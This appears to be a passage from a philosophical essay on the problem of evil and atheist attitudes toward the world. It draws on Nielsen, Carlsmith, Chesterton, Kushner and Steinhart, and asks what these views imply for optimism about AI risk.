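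Nagasawa's argument can weaken a forecast that rests on the optimism he attacks. Someone might expect AI to turn out well because she feels that things are basically all right, much as Yudkowsky once did. If natural selection, which produced her, caused suffering for hundreds of millions of years, that feeling is a poor reason for confidence. But if she bases her forecast on how AI systems behave in tests, that history gives her little reason to change it. Theists gain no advantage here, because heaven could make up for a catastrophe without making it less likely.

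The verdict on whether the world is good overall may depend more on the forecast for AI than the other way around. If Kahane is right that the future could be long enough to outweigh the past, that verdict might depend on what people do with AI. Nagasawa's verdict covers only the foreseeable future, so it would miss most of this effect.

### Safe places in an indifferent universe

In *Notes on deep atheism* (2025), the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen finds reason for optimism even in an indifferent universe. He does not believe in God and sees nothing obviously friendly in the laws of physics, but he says people live in a relatively safe and friendly local enclave. Several billion people will eat more than 2,000 calories a day for most of their lives, learn to read and live to at least 70.

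Nielsen points out that his optimism depends on facts about the universe that did not have to be true. We can imagine universes that no creature inside them could understand or control. In ours, tiny physical systems such as human beings can do mathematics, discover simple theories that work, and use them to change their surroundings. Living things can repair and reproduce themselves, bodies have immune systems, and people can set up courts and armies to protect one another. Nielsen calls his position "optimistic cosmism".

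He recognizes that we could only find ourselves in a universe that allows creatures like us. This makes our existence less surprising, but the argument doesn't depend on surprise. Vaccines show that people can protect themselves from at least some natural dangers, whatever the chances were that a universe would permit them.

A harder problem is that the knowledge people use to build safe places can also destroy those places. Nielsen roughly describes Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis as the idea that many civilizations will at some point invent a technology that destroys them. If nearly all civilizations do, safe places are possible but temporary. Nielsen mentions that this might explain why we see no sign of aliens, a possibility that the astronomer Carl Sagan raised in 1978. Nielsen says the prospect of artificial superintelligence is testing his habitual optimism.

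His examples show that protection is possible in an indifferent universe. But immune systems and courts, like aircraft safety, improve through failures that leave survivors, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that could kill everyone.

Nielsen also observes that people rarely form their basic attitude to the universe by weighing evidence. A father whose child dies of cancer doesn't revise his estimate of infant mortality, but he may come to feel that the world is far more hostile than he had thought. That feeling can be understandable without being a good guide to the risks of a new technology, and so can the confidence of someone whose life has gone well.

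### Love without trust

Carlsmith thinks the problem of evil threatens people's love of God or the world at least as much as it threatens their beliefs. His clearest example is Ivan Karamazov, who expects a final harmony at the end of time, when a mother will embrace the man who tortured her child. Ivan thinks he may then cry out with everyone else that God is just, but he still refuses heaven. Someone can therefore believe that everything will end well and still not love the world.

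In *Loving a world you don't trust*, the final essay of his series, Carlsmith asks whether someone can love the world without believing that it will end well. He largely shares the deep atheist's mistrust. By trust he means roughly the belief that something will reliably turn out good, and he thinks people should decide case by case how much to trust. But he argues that how much people trust something doesn't determine their other attitudes toward it. Parents can love a five-year-old whom they would never trust with the family's money. A hiker can find a mountain beautiful while knowing that she would die if she tried to climb it.

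Carlsmith borrows a distinction from the psychologist Erich Fromm, who described two ideal types of parental love in 1956. "Father love" depends on whether the child meets a standard, while "mother love" does not. Since real mothers and fathers can show either, Carlsmith suggests calling them assessment love and acceptance love. Both types of parent can see the same faults in a child and make the same predictions about him, but the accepting parent does not give up on him when he fails.

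The English writer G. K. Chesterton took a similar attitude to the whole world, and called his acceptance of it a kind of patriotism. He saw the world as our family's fortress rather than a boarding house, so "the more miserable it is the less we should leave it". Chesterton wanted people to both love the world and hate what is wrong with it, as a patriot might be ashamed of her country's prisons and campaign to improve them.

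Carlsmith finds this loyalty in Tony Kushner's play *Angels in America*. Prior Walter, who is dying of AIDS in 1980s New York, goes up to heaven, where the angels tell him that death would be a mercy and that worse is coming. He doesn't deny this, and he knows that his pain will return when he leaves, but he asks for more life and goes back because the earth is his home.

Forgiveness is harder to apply to the world. Carlsmith thinks that if no mind created nature, its cruelty has a kind of innocence beneath it. Someone angry about a parasite can trace the harm back to genes and then to atoms, none of which knew what they were doing. This may well calm her, but it is not quite forgiveness, because there was never anyone to blame. Forgiveness makes more sense towards people. In another scene from Kushner's play, two characters say a Jewish prayer for the dead over Roy Cohn, a cruel man who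 never repented, and end it by swearing at him.

None of these attitudes gives anyone a reason to relax about AI. An engineer can feel loyal to humanity and still think humanity will probably build a dangerous system. Her loyalty may be why she keeps trying to prevent that.

### Can reverence survive the worst?

Many people who do not believe in God still feel something like reverence for reality as a whole. Carlsmith contrasts Sagan's wonder at the dark and mostly empty universe with the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft's dread of it, though the two could have agreed on every fact about it. In between are people to whom reality as a whole means nothing in particular. Carlsmith recalls a speaker at an atheist club who suggested that ultimate frisbee could replace religious meaning.

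Revering everything that exists raises its own version of the problem of evil. If the whole world is holy, as the poet Allen Ginsberg declared, then Alzheimer's disease and factory farms are holy too. And if reality deserves reverence simply for being real, the worst possible world would also deserve it. Carlsmith asks, "Are any universes not glorious?" If every possible universe is glorious, calling ours glorious doesn't distinguish it from any other.

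The philosopher Eric Steinhart, in *The painful holiness of the real* (2025), defends reverence by denying that suffering counts against it. He identifies the holy with a creative power that produces as much intrinsic value as it can, in forms such as complexity and beauty. In his view, evolution produces such value well, and it inevitably causes great suffering. He argues that pain is neither good nor evil but protective, because people who cannot feel it usually die young from injuries and infections. Atheists who see the world this way expect it to be just as it is, so systemic evil does not disappoint them.

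Steinhart can keep his reverence almost whatever happens, but mainly because he no longer counts the strongest evidence against it, such as the pain of an untreatable cancer, which protects nobody. By his measure, a complex and beautiful world full of misery could also be better than a simpler and happier one, though few people living in the miserable world would agree.

Carlsmith's reverence for the universe is conditional. He concedes that people mostly revere particular things, such as music or light in the trees, and seldom parasites. He also thinks loyalty has limits. If we found ourselves in hell, we could love the others there and what the place might have been, but not hell as it was, and we ought to destroy it. His reverence therefore depends partly on luck. In the Book of Job, Satan suspects that Job worships God only because he is rich and healthy, and someone could likewise suspect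 that a writer admires the universe only because he lives comfortably.

Prior partly answers that suspicion, since he still wants to live after losing his health. But he is one character in a play, and people who come to hate the world after great suffering are not making a mistake. Loyalty holds up better than reverence because it doesn't require anyone to call the worst things good, just as a nurse can stay with a dying patient all night without finding anything holy in the disease.

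Carlsmith admits that nobody yet knows how much good the world contains compared with its pain. He thinks the answer depends partly on us, because we are part of the world, and he writes that "we are creating God as we go". If people built AI carelessly and ruined the future, the world would contain less to revere, and they would be partly at fault.
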